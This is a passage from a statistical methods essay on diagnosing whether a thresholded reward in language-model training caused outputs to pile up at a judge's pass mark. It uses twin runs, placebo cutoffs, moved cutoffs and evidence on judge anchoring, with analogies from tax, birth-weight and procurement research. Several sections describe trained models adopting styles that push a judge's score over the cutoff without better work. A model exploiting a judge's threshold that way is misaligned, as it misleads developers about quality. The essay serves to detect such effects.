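Suppose log R varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between one trained model and one twin then has a standard deviation of 0.28, so chance could easily produce a ratio as high as 1.7. With five runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.13, and chance would rarely push the ratio above 1.3. Chance could therefore easily explain the factor of 1.5 in the table above if there were only one twin, but would rarely explain it with five runs of each kind. Resampling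 prompts doesn't measure this variation, because it comes from differences between training runs.

Five extra runs may take too much compute for a large model. The developer could instead train from the last checkpoint with each reward for, say, a tenth of the usual steps. The effect will probably be smaller, but the comparison is still fair because both runs are the same length.

### A series of checkpoints

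Scoring several saved checkpoints takes comparatively little compute and shows when the spike appeared. If R was already 8 before training with the thresholded reward and 9 at the end, the reward cannot have caused most of the spike. If R stayed near 3 through several earlier checkpoints and began rising within the first steps of training with the thresholded reward, the timing fits a threshold effect.

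A series also guards against an unlucky choice of reference. A single checkpoint may have an unusually high or low R, perhaps because the developer saved it during an unstable period. With five checkpoints before the change, the analyst can see the usual variation and any trend.

New prompts, a length penalty and the sharpening that comes with reinforcement learning may all begin at the same time as the thresholded reward, so we cannot use timing to isolate the effect of the reward jump. A gradual rise in R afterwards does not isolate it either, because Tomihari's model became steadily more concentrated without any cutoff.

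Extending the earlier trend is also risky. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5 percent from one checkpoint and 55 percent from the other. Since models with the same score can respond very differently to further training, R might have changed during another thousand steps without a threshold, even if it was flat before the reward.

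### Base models that cannot follow the format

A base model may fail at a task because it hasn't learned how to present an answer. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. These models had never trained on that template. Without it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was much more accurate before reinforcement learning, and much of its apparent gain from that training only brought it up to that level.

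Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for the same kind of problem in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the accuracy each paper reported with figures from official releases or standardized evaluations. If a paper reports a starting accuracy that is too low, the gain from training looks larger than it was.

Format failures can also create a false spike. Suppose a rubric gives 20 points for headings and another 20 for original data, which hardly any report contains. If the base model never writes headings, its otherwise good reports score 60. After instruction tuning teaches it to add headings, the same reports score 80, the pass mark. A comparison with the base model would then suggest that the pass mark caused the spike.

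The analyst can try the base model with and without the chat template, and with a few example reports in the prompt. If R at 80 changes substantially between these settings, the instruction-tuned model or a later checkpoint is a safer reference. The sampling protocol requires counting invalid outputs separately, but this does not catch the missing headings, because the judge gave those reports valid marks.

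### References that have already met the cutoff

The opposite error occurs when the reference model has already been trained with the same or a similar cutoff. Suppose an early round of training with a pass mark of 80 raised R from 1.5 to 8, and the final round raised it to 9. If the analyst uses the checkpoint from just before the final round as the reference, the trained model's R is only 1.1 times as high. The analyst would find almost no effect, although the threshold caused most of the spike.

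I know of no experiment that measures this for spikes.

The nearest evidence is about accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly any reward. A small change in such a model may only mean that the earlier training left little room for change.

The earlier exposure may have come from training other than reinforcement learning. A developer may have trained the model to imitate reports that scored at least 80, as in the music experiment described above, or to imitate another model that had learned to pass at 80. Even a model released as a base model may have seen such reports in mid-training. The twin run does not solve this problem, because it starts from the same checkpoint and inherits its spike.

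To fix this, the analyst can list every training stage that rewarded or filtered outputs by score, and add the last checkpoint before the first such stage as a second reference. This second reference has the problems of older checkpoints, including format failures and sharpening. If R rises mainly between the two references, the analyst should examine the stages between them before concluding that the cutoff had no effect.

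### Scorers that err differently on the two models

Using one judge for both models does not guarantee equal treatment. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a worked example with a judge that passes or fails each output. The old system's true pass rate is 63 percent and the new one's is 65 percent, a gain of 2.0 points. The judge wrongly passes 5 percent of bad outputs from either system. It recognizes 90 percent of the old system's good outputs but only 87 percent of the new one's. The measured pass rates are

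old: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent

new: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent

Because the judge makes different errors on the two systems, the true gain of 2.0 points is measured as a loss of 0.25. More test cases would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the judge made the same errors on both systems, the measured gain would shrink to 1.7 points but stay positive.

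A spike at the cutoff is especially sensitive to such errors, because a one-point difference moves a report across it. Suppose each model writes 600 reports that deserve between 79 and 80. The judge gives 80 to half of the reference model's reports and 79 to the rest, so R is 1. If the trained model's style raises the judge's scores slightly, so that four fifths of its reports get 80, R is 4 even though the reports are equally good. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this error, because the style is in the text.

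Whether this is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the thresholded reward taught the model a style that raises the judge's score from 79 to 80, then the reward caused the spike, even though the reports got no better. That isn't true if the style came from ordinary instruction tuning. A twin run helps tell these cases apart because its reports should share most of the style that the rest of training produced.

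Schultzberg recommends having people label samples from both systems to estimate or bound the judge's bias. For a spike at 80, the most useful sample is a random selection of reports that the judge scored from 77 to 82. If people rate the two models' 80s equally but rate the trained model's 79s lower than the reference model's, the judge is probably using a different cutoff for each model.

### When the developer releases no earlier checkpoint

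An outsider often has access only to the finished model. A related open model, or an older release from the same developer, can serve as a rough reference. It shows which heaps the judge produces on these tasks, but it may differ from the finished model in size, data and every stage of training. Several such models are better than one. If five unrelated models all have an R of about 3 at 80 and the finished model has an R of 9, the judge's number preference is unlikely to explain the difference, but sharpening or style still might.

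Human-written reports can give a similar check on the judge, as long as their writers were not aiming at the pass mark. If the weights are open, an outsider can also train the finished model further, but this will not show what the model was like before it was trained on the original reward.

The developer can make the full comparison possible without releasing weights by publishing the two counts in R for each prompt and checkpoint, along with the judge's version and the sampling settings. An outside auditor would still have to confirm that the developer had counted every output. Without the published counts, the auditor has to look for evidence in the finished model's own scores, at score values where the reward did not change.

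## Testing cutoffs that were never rewarded

An auditor who has only the finished model can still compare the rewarded cutoff with scores where the reward did not jump. If the reward jumped at 80 but not at 60, 70 or 90, the auditor can calculate the local ratio R at all four scores and see whether 80 stands out. The other three are called placebo cutoffs, after the dummy pills in drug trials. If R is about 3 at all four, the judge's preference for round numbers is enough to explain the spike at 80. If R is 9 at 80 and 3 at the others, something specific to 80 raised it.

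### Choosing the placebos

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate placebo cutoffs, the window w and the matching rules before calculating any ratio.
2. Remove every placebo whose windows overlap those of the true cutoff.
3. Keep the placebos that resemble the true cutoff in roundness, position on the scale and number of outputs nearby.
4. Calculate R at the true cutoff and at each remaining placebo.
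5. Rank the ratios and note where the true cutoff comes.

If the windows overlapped, a spike at 80 would distort the comparison used to test it. With one-point windows, the count at 80 is the numerator of R(80) and the denominator of R(81), so a tall bar at 80 lowers R(81) and makes 80 look more exceptional. With five-point windows, 75 and 85 must also be excluded from the comparison. Reports scoring from 75 to 79, for example, are in the upper window of R(75) and the lower window of R(80).

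Roundness is usually the most important feature to match when choosing placebo cutoffs. Suppose that training had no effect at the cutoff of 80, and that because of the judge's habits, R is about 3 at multiples of 10, 2 at other multiples of 5, and 1 or less elsewhere. R happens to be 3.2 at 80, behind 3.5 at 60 and 3.3 at 90. If the analyst uses every eligible whole score from 1 to 99, there are 96 placebos and 80 ranks third out of 97, which looks suspicious. If the analyst uses only the other multiples of 10 as placebos, 80 ranks third out of nine, which is unremarkable.

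People also favor round numbers even when they would gain by being precise. *Left-Digit Bias* (Patel, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 4,223 US consumers named the highest price they would pay for each of 20 household products. The rules gave them a financial reason to name their exact limit, but spikes at whole-dollar prices still made up about 13 percent of the answers when there was no sales tax.

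Kleven and Waseem had to deal with this in Pakistan, where the tax notches are at round incomes that many people would report anyway. In the 2013 version of their study, they handle it by adding round-number terms to the fitted curve:

n_j = polynomial in y_j + Σ ρ_r × [1 if y_j is a multiple of r, otherwise 0] + terms for the window + error

Here ρ_r is the extra number of taxpayers at each multiple of r. Because the window has its own terms, only round incomes outside it determine ρ_r, and those incomes serve as placebos. The formula adds the same number of people at every multiple of r, but a judge's heap is usually larger where there are more reports to round. Comparing ratios avoids this problem.

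R depends on the slope of the distribution, so it changes with the cutoff's position on the scale. For the earlier bell curve with an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 10, a five-point window gives an R of 1.3 at 80 but 5.7 at 50, although the curve has no jump at either score. Placebos close to the real cutoff, on both sides, such as 70 and 90, are therefore better than distant ones.

Ratios from a handful of outputs can be extreme by chance. *Effect of birthweight measurement quality improvement on low birthweight prevalence* studied 1,383 births in rural Ethiopia and gives a heaping index, the share of births near a round weight that staff recorded at exactly that weight. The index was 0.78 at both 2,500 and 3,000 grams, even though the heap at 2,500 grams contained 75 births and the one at 3,000 contained 360. Ranking the weights by heap size would have made 3,000 grams stand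 out, but ranking them by the index would have put 1,500 grams first, with a value of 1.0 based on only two births.

### The smallest possible p-value

If the reward had no effect at 80 and the placebos match it well, each score in the set was equally likely to have the highest ratio. With m placebos, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of placebos with an R at least as high as the true cutoff's) / (m + 1)

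The p-value reaches its minimum, 1/(m + 1), when the true cutoff ranks first. This minimum is high on ordinary scoring scales. The table leaves out the two ends of each scale because scores can pile up there for other reasons.

| Scale and pass mark | Placebo cutoffs | m | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100, pass mark 80 | Other multiples of 10 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0 to 100, pass mark 80 | Other multiples of 5, one-point windows | 18 | 0.053 |
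| 0 to 100, pass mark 80 | Other multiples of 5, five-point windows | 16 | 0.059 |
| 1 to 10, pass mark 8 | Whole scores from 2 to 6 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 0 to 5, pass mark 4 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

None of these tests can reach significance at the conventional 0.05 level, however large the spike, because they have too few placebos. A test at that level needs at least 19. Generating more reports would make each ratio more precise but wouldn't lower the smallest possible p-value, which depends on the number of placebos.

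Using all multiples of 5 brings the smallest possible p-value close to 0.05, but ten of the 18 placebos end in 5. If the judge's heaps at these ten are always smaller than at multiples of 10, none of the ten has a real chance of ranking first. Only eight placebos could then outrank the pass mark of 80, so the probability that it ranks first by chance is about 0.11, not 0.053.

Even fewer placebos may be usable. If the model with an average of 85 writes 10,000 reports, the bell curve puts about 130 reports at a score of 70, 18 at 60 and one at 50. An analyst who requires at least 100 reports at each score in a one-point comparison can keep only two multiples of 10, 70 and 90, so the floor rises to 0.33. Adding 75, 85 and 95 as placebos lowers it to 0.17.

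On coarse scales, then, the ranking is better as a description than as a significance test. A finer scale helps only if the scores are spread across it. Allowing decimals adds no useful placebos if the judge almost always gives whole numbers, but a reward model with continuous scores may provide dozens.

The ranking also ignores how far ahead the true cutoff is. An R of 9 and an R of 3.6 get the same p-value if no placebo exceeds 3.5, so the analyst should report the ratios themselves. The analyst can also estimate how unusual a ratio is by assuming that log R follows a normal distribution across matched scores. If eight placebos center on an R of 3 and their log R has a standard deviation of 0.1, another score of the same kind would exceed about 3.9 only one time in 40, so an R of 9 is far outside the expected range. This result is less secure than the rank because eight values are too few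 to check the assumption of normality.

Placebo cutoffs give some protection against sharpening because the simple formula for sharpening multiplies log R by the same factor α at every score. The heaps therefore keep their order, and 80 cannot move from third place to first. An existing lead can still widen. With an α of 2, for example, ratios of 3.3 and 3.0 become 10.9 and 9. If training sharpens high scores more than low ones, as Tomihari's results suggest, the order may change too, which is another reason to prefer placebos close to the cutoff.

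### Why neighboring placebos are not independent

Eighteen placebos provide less information than eighteen separate experiments. Where windows overlap, the same reports raise one ratio and lower the next. Rounding links neighboring ratios even when their windows don't overlap, because a judge that rounds a 77 up to 80 has one fewer report to round down to 75. All the ratios also come from the same prompts, so a single prompt that produces hundreds of near-identical reports can affect several ratios.

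The rank formula requires every score in the set to have been equally likely to come first, which can hold even when the scores are not independent, for instance if every pair of ratios is equally correlated. Dependence between neighbors usually breaks this condition, because a score in the middle of the list has two close neighbors and a score at the end has one. Spacing the placebos further apart reduces the problem but leaves fewer of them.

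### Placebo locations in unemployment research

*A Permutation Test for the Regression Kink Design* (Ganong and Jäger, 2017) develops a ranking test for studies of unemployment benefits. In many countries, benefits rise with a person's previous income up to a cap. If higher benefits keep people out of work longer, the relationship between previous income and time out of work should change slope at the cap. But a smooth curve can resemble two straight lines that meet at an angle, so a standard analysis may find a change of slope where there is none.

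Ganong and Jäger estimate the slope change at the real kink and at many other incomes, then check how extreme the estimate at the real kink is. They include the real kink in the ranking, which is why the formula has a "+ 1". In simulations based on Austrian and Swedish data, a common method with a nominal error rate of 5 percent found nonexistent kinks 38 and 37 percent of the time, while the ranking test's error rate stayed at 5 percent.

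The ranking test was also less able to find real effects. When Ganong and Jäger added a true kink to the simulated data, the test always found it in the Swedish data but missed it in the Austrian data 73 percent of the time. The Austrian estimates at placebo incomes tended to be positive, like the estimate at the true kink, so the true kink did not stand out. The test could miss a reward cutoff in the same way. If R ranges from 2 to 12 at other multiples of 10, training could triple R at 80 from 3 to 9 without making it the highest.

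Their p-value is exact only if the kink's location was effectively drawn at random from the locations in the ranking. Nobody chooses a pass mark at random from 1 to 99. Assuming a random choice among the multiples of 10 is easier to defend, but not if the developer looked at a histogram and chose 80 because many reports already scored just above 79.

Ganong and Jäger suggest several ways to choose the placebo locations. Researchers can model the process that sets the kink, such as a rule tying the cap to wage growth, or use the alternatives that lawmakers debated. They can also use a narrow range of incomes in which people have similar characteristics, or fall back on the whole range of the data. A developer's planning notes may list the pass marks under consideration. If these were 60, 70, 80 and 90, the three that the developer rejected are well-justified placebos, but with only three,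 the p-value can't fall below 0.25.

Ganong and Jäger test for effects in both directions by doubling the smaller one-sided p-value. If the estimate at the real kink is the 20th lowest of 1,000, the one-sided p-value is 2 percent and the two-sided p-value is 4 percent. A thresholded reward should raise R, so a one-sided test is reasonable if the analyst commits to it beforehand. With 18 placebos, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.105.

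### Birth weights around 1,500 grams

A dispute about newborn babies shows how much the interpretation of placebo cutoffs can matter. Doctors classify babies under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and many hospitals use the classification when deciding how much care to give. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) compared US babies on either side of the line. Babies just below it received more care and died less often, which suggested that the extra care saved lives.

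But recorded birth weights have heaps at multiples of 100 grams and at whole ounces, partly because many scales are imprecise. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, found that babies at the 100-gram heaps were less healthy than babies of similar weight and more often had mothers who had not finished high school. A baby recorded at exactly 1,500 grams is on the heavier side of the line, so the heap makes that side look less healthy even if the extra care does nothing.

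If so, the same difference should appear at weights with no medical significance. Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2011), in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, repeated the comparison at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, using two measures of mortality. With a window of 30 grams on each side, all 42 estimates showed lower mortality just below the multiple. Of the 21 weights, 18 are true placebos, because 1,500 grams is the threshold being tested and 1,000 and 2,500 grams are also medical thresholds. The smallest possible p-value from a ranking test here would therefore be 0.053, the same as for multiples of 5 on a 100-point scale.

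The 42 estimates are not independent. A death in the first 28 days also counts as a death in the first year, so the two mortality measures overlap. In the analyses that extend 85 grams on each side of a cutoff, neighboring windows also overlap, so a baby weighing 1,450 grams is in the comparisons at both 1,400 and 1,500 grams.

Almond and colleagues had also tested the placebo weights. They reported that the differences there were less convincing than at 1,500 grams and took this as support for their result, but Barreca and colleagues reject that reading. The disagreement depends partly on whether one looks at the placebos individually or together. Babies just below the 100-gram marks tended to have better Apgar scores, a rating of health shortly after birth. Few of these differences were statistically significant individually, but the pattern across all the weights was clear.

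Even placebos as round as the real cutoff may not match it. Barreca and colleagues point out that ounce heaps fall alternately above and below successive 100-gram marks. The ounce heap nearest 1,500 grams is 3 grams above it, at 53 ounces, while those nearest 1,400 and 1,600 are 11 or 12 grams below. The 1,300 and 1,700 marks are better matches because each has an ounce heap no more than 4 grams above it. A score scale can have the same problem if a rubric produces its own heaps, such as at multiples of 8, so the analyst should plot every individual score before choosing placebos.

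To remove the bias, Barreca and colleagues dropped the babies at the heaps. The estimates at the placebo weights then scattered around zero, and the effect at 1,500 grams largely disappeared. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues stressed in a published comment, *Saving Babies?* (2011), how sensitive the original estimates were to leaving out babies right around the line. Almond, Doyle and colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) that the effects shrank without these babies but remained large, and that in low-quality hospitals they were similar with or without them. Dropping the heaps removes babies whom the care may have helped as well as those who distort the comparison, so this check alone cannot settle the dispute.

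Dropping the heap also has mixed results for scores. In the earlier table of three trained models, the analyst can ignore the reports at 80 and divide the count at 81 by the count at 79. This gives 6 for the model in which every passing score became more common, so the check can confirm a step at the cutoff. It gives 1 for the model whose extra reports all scored exactly 80, because dropping the reports at 80 removes the whole spike.

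The two sides agreed on the size of the heap but disagreed about which babies were in it. Almond and colleagues argued that nobody had shifted recorded weights to qualify babies for care, because the heaps at 1,400 and 1,600 grams are similar to the one at 1,500. Barreca and colleagues call that argument compelling. It is also the closest parallel to the question of whether the heap at 80 is larger than the judge's scoring habits alone would make it.

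### When no placebo matches

If the true cutoff is the only score with some special property, no other score in the same data can show what it would have looked like without the reward. Suppose a developer set a pass mark of 65 and used the judge that Shaikh and colleagues studied, whose favorite grade was 65. The heap at 65 could easily rank first among the multiples of 5 before any training. The test would then give its lowest possible p-value, 0.053, even though the reward did not cause the heap.

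Such a coincidence may be more likely than it seems. A score of 65 was also the standard pass mark in New York's Regents exams. A judging model may have learned from human writing to give 65 to barely adequate essays, although no one seems to have tested this. If developers and judges both follow human grading conventions, pass marks will often be scores that the judge tends to give anyway.

Other causes can make the true cutoff stand out in the same way. The judge's instructions may describe 80 as the minimum for good work. The 20-point rubric requirement and the filter described earlier can also produce a heap or an edge at 80 and nowhere else. In each case 80 ranks first, and adding more placebos would make the result look stronger without providing more evidence about the reward.

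The analyst then needs evidence from outside the existing data, such as the same judge's scores for reports whose writers had no reason to aim for 80, or a new training run with the reward cutoff at a different score.

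## Moving the rewarded cutoff to see whether the spike follows

A developer who still has the earlier checkpoint can put the reward jump at a different score, train again, and see where the outputs pile up. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the new cutoffs before training. At least one should be a score that is not round, such as 73.
2. Start every run from the last checkpoint before the thresholded reward.
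3. Change only the score at which the reward jumps. The size of the jump, the prompts, any penalties and the number of steps stay the same.
4. Train several times at each cutoff, including the original one, with different seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts.
5. Give all the finished models the same prompts, keep every output (a filter at the cutoff would also make the edge move), and score the outputs with one frozen scorer that has no information about the cutoff.
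6. Calculate the local ratio R at every cutoff for every model.

Training the finished model a little longer with the new cutoff may take less compute, but the old spike could survive even if the old cutoff caused it. The model already writes many reports that score 80, and all of them pass at 73, so the new reward does not discourage them. An analyst would then mistake the surviving spike for a heap.

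### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the models trained with a pass mark of 80 have an R of 9 at 80 and 1 at 73. The table gives the ratios to expect after retraining with a pass mark of 73.

| Cause of the original spike | R at 80 after retraining | R at 73 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The reward alone | 1 | 9 |
| A heap alone | 9 | 1 |
| A heap of 3, tripled by the reward | 3 | 3 |

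These values follow from the step that the standard theory predicts. With the pass mark at 73, reports scoring 79 and 80 both pass, so training multiplies their numbers by the same factor and R at 80 falls back to the height of the heap. R at 73 rises by the height of the step, because reports scoring 73 now pass while those scoring 72 fail.

When both causes contribute, part of the spike stays at 80. The third row also gives two estimates of the reward's effect, both a factor of 3: R falls from 9 to 3 at 80 and rises from 1 to 3 at 73. In practice the two estimates may differ somewhat, because moving the cutoff changes how many reports pass. If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, 16 percent of its reports pass at 80 and 38 percent at 73. In Mroueh's analysis of GRPO, the height of the step depends on the pass rate, so the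 new spike could be taller or shorter than the old one.

Sharpening belongs in the second row because, if reinforcement learning enlarges the judge's heap at 80 regardless of the cutoff, the larger heap will appear in both sets of runs.

The reward can still be partly responsible for a spike that stays at 80 when the cutoff moves. Suppose the model has one stock report that always scores 80, and training with any cutoff of 80 or less makes the model produce that report most of the time. The spike will then stay at 80 when the cutoff moves to 73, because the stock report still passes. If the cutoff moves to 83, the report fails and the spike should shrink. The developer should therefore try cutoffs both above and below the original.

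The spike might also disappear from 80 without appearing at 73. In that case the reward at 80 was probably part of the cause, but only in combination with something that 73 lacks, such as a common type of report that scores 80.

### Why one cutoff should not be round

The judge's scores probably heap at 70 too, so a spike there after the cutoff moves from 80 to 70 would prove little. Few judges give 73 often, so a new spike at 73 is much harder to explain without the reward.

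But a judge that avoids 73 causes a different problem. If it gives only multiples of 5, pass marks from 71 to 75 all have the same effect, because the lowest passing score is always 75. The spike would then appear at 75, where the judge may already have a heap. Before training, the analyst should check the reference model's scores for a non-round number that the judge gives fairly often, and record where the new spike should appear.

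### How many runs to train

As with twin runs, a single run at each cutoff proves little. Suppose the developer plans ten runs and randomly assigns five to a pass mark of 80 and five to 73. There are 252 ways to make that assignment. If the location of the cutoff had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that the five runs rewarded at 80 had the five highest values of R at 80, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

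With three runs at each cutoff, there are 20 ways to divide the runs between the two cutoffs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With two runs at each, there are six ways, and the smallest is 0.17. Even three runs per cutoff can therefore give a lower p-value than the eight placebo cutoffs at multiples of 10, for which the minimum was 0.11.

Random assignment also ensures that chance really did choose the location of the threshold, as Ganong and Jäger's ranking test requires.

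### Thresholds that moved in Denmark and Colombia

Some governments move their tax thresholds often enough to give economists a similar test. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the smooth-curve estimator, used the tax records of the whole Danish population. Wage earners bunched at the income where the top tax bracket began, and the bunching moved when that income changed from year to year. Chetty and colleagues also found that larger changes in the tax rate implied larger elasticities. The size of a reward jump could also matter in AI training, so a developer should keep it constant when moving the jump. Otherwise, a difference between two runs could come from either the jump's size or its location.

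Colombian public procurement comes closer to a designed experiment. Agencies can use a quick, lightly regulated procedure for purchases with an estimated value below a legal limit. The law sets this limit in monthly minimum wages, and it depends on which of five budget bands the agency belongs to. The government resets the minimum wage every January, so all the limits move in pesos by between 3.5 and 23 percent a year, while round peso amounts stay the same. For agencies in the lowest band, the limit was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025.

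Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase limits than a smooth curve predicts, equal to 86 percent of all purchases in the last 5 percent below the limits. They also express the excess as b, the number of extra purchases divided by the average number the curve predicts for a bin 1 percent of the limit wide.

| Where they looked for a spike | b |
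|---|---|
| At the agency's actual limit for that year | 30.8 |
| At the limit calculated with the previous year's minimum wage | −1.3 |
| At the limit calculated with the next year's minimum wage | −1.1 |

In a comparison of budget bands, b averaged 32.4 at an agency's own limit and −0.9 at the limits of other bands. Excluding all values in whole millions of pesos left b at 31.6, so rounding could not have produced the spike.

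They also used agencies in higher bands as a baseline for agencies in the two lowest bands, at the same peso values and in the same year. This baseline includes the round-number spikes and gave an excess of 41,165 purchases, compared with 34,223 from a smooth curve for the same two bands. Similarly, models trained with a pass mark of 73 can serve as a baseline at 80 that includes the judge's heap.

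A small part of the Colombian spike followed the limit for a reason other than the incentive. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked at purchases that the limit did not affect, such as direct contracts, which agencies may use at any value for certain purposes. Most groups of these purchases still had a small spike exactly at the limit, with b around 1. Officials seem to sometimes write down the legal limit because it is a familiar number. The researchers estimate that this accounts for roughly a tenth of the main spike. A judging model that knows the pass mark could also give that score because it is familiar.

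Agencies in different bands also differ in size and in what they buy, and nobody assigned them to bands at random. The yearly changes reduce this problem because each agency's limit moves while the agency stays much the same.

### Token budgets and token limits

No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical language models with different score cutoffs and compared their score distributions. The closest evidence concerns answer length, measured in tokens (words or word fragments).

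In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, for 300 steps at each of four budgets (1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tokens), keeping all other settings the same. In each run, the average length settled near the budget during training. They then tested the models on four sets of problems, with a maximum length of 32,000 tokens instead of the 4,000 used in training.

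| Budget | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,049 | 1,189 | 1,669 | 2,665 | 1,643 |
| 1,500 | 1,353 | 1,582 | 2,084 | 3,458 | 2,119 |
| 1,750 | 1,516 | 2,059 | 2,261 | 3,803 | 2,410 |
| 2,000 | 1,556 | 1,869 | 2,448 | 3,976 | 2,462 |

Average length clearly rises with the budget, although the last two budgets give similar averages, and on Minerva the order is reversed. But an average can follow the budget without any answers clustering near it. If half of the answers had 1,000 tokens and half had 3,000, the average would be 2,000 with no answer near that length. With a budget of 2,000, the model averaged about 1,600 tokens on MATH problems and about 4,000 on the harder AIME problems.

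The training method also pushes the average toward the budget directly. If L is the length of an answer and B the budget, the reward is

task reward − λ × max((L − B)/B, 0)

After each batch, the algorithm raises λ if the average length was above the budget B and lowers it if the average was below, so the averages should follow the budget if the method works at all. The penalty is zero at the budget and grows gradually above it. Under the standard theory, the density ratio for a given prompt would therefore be flat up to B and then decline, with no jump. The experiment is good evidence that changing one number in the reward can shift a model's behavior in a controlled way, but it is not good evidence that a spike would follow a moved cutoff.

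*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with a real jump at 4,000 tokens. A correct answer earned the full reward up to that limit and nothing beyond it. In one run of DeepSeek-R1-7B, the average length fell to about 2,000 tokens and stayed there, although one might expect a maximum to make answers pile up just below it.

The researchers attribute this to the mix of prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and later in training all 16 earned the reward on nearly 40 percent of prompts. These were mostly easy problems with short answers, and the researchers believe the model adapted too closely to them. This explanation is probably incomplete, because this kind of algorithm learns almost nothing from a prompt when all 16 answers get the same reward. When the researchers replaced the prompts on which either all 16 answers or none earned the reward, the average length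 first dropped and then rose back toward the limit.

The plateau at 2,000 tokens is what one might expect from a step in the reward. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns as much as one of 3,900, so the model gains nothing by getting close to the limit. Getting close may even reduce its reward, because a model that can't control its length exactly will sometimes run over. An average of 2,000 does not rule out a small pile-up near 4,000, but most answers evidently did not move toward the limit.

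Incentives can fail to produce spikes among people too. *Frictions and taxpayer responses*, which covers 40 years of British income tax and social security thresholds, found no bunching among employees where the marginal tax rate rose. Only a minority of employees bunched below one notch, even though in some years those who did not respond paid an extra 9 percent of their earnings in contributions. So if the retrained models have no spike at 73, the new reward may still have changed their behavior in other ways. The analyst can check whether their pass rate at 73 rose.

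### Cutoffs that the model can reach

The model must also sometimes reach the new cutoff. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model work out a user's taste by asking the user to compare pairs of movies. The model then gave its estimate as a list of numbers, and a program measured its similarity to the user's true preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. The reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at four cutoffs with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

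| Similarity cutoff | Result after PPO training |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33 |
| 0.88 | 42.00 |
| 0.90 | 33.67 |
| 0.95 | 4.33 |

They attribute the collapse at 0.95 to rewards being too rare for the algorithm to learn from. They also note that with a cutoff below about 0.80, the model would earn the reward almost every time, so the reward would barely distinguish good estimates from bad ones. The result appears to be the percentage of estimates above the reward's own cutoff. If so, the test became stricter along with the reward, and part of the drop would have happened even if all four models had been equally good.

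A developer who moved the cutoff from 0.88 to 0.95 would probably find no spike at the new location, whatever had caused the old one. The reference model's pass rates can help to avoid such a wasted run. If a model passes a prompt 10 percent of the time, about 81 percent of groups of 16 outputs will contain both passes and failures, and so give GRPO a training signal. At a pass rate of either 1 percent or 99 percent, only about 15 percent of groups will.

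For the bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, pass marks of 73 and 83 have pass rates of 38 and 10 percent, so both are usable. A pass mark of 95 has a pass rate of 0.6 percent, which is too low to be usable. Pass rates can differ widely between prompts, so it is better to count the prompts with a pass rate in the usable range than to rely on the average.

### Hiding the cutoff from the scorer

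If the judge's instructions state the pass mark, the judge's own heap may move with it, as described earlier. The spike could then follow the cutoff to 73 even if both sets of models write identical reports.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examines a related weakness and shows that extra information can easily shift a judge's scores. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, the judge received only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another version added that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and an earlier attempt's score. That score was a random number below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, so it carried no information about the text.

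Of 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave valid scores. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they received the extra details. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts scoring at least 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1. A shift of less than one point in the average can therefore greatly change the share of texts that reach a cutoff.

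On one creative-writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7 to nearly 100 percent when the prompt included an earlier score and an attempt number. The result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that the model reacted more to the presence of these details than to the value of the score. Because the two details appeared together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score.

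Kapetanovic and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier scores and revision details. On the one numerical task where they tried this, the average still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. The instruction did work on a separate task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. The extra details had lowered accuracy on that task by 7.8 percentage points, and the estimated loss was zero with the instruction.

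The experiment varied earlier scores but not the pass mark, so it did not test whether judges drift toward a stated cutoff. It did show that a warning is an unreliable safeguard. The judge should return only a score, and a separate program should compare that score with the cutoff and calculate the reward. The scoring guide must be the same in every run and must not describe any cutoff as the minimum for acceptable work.

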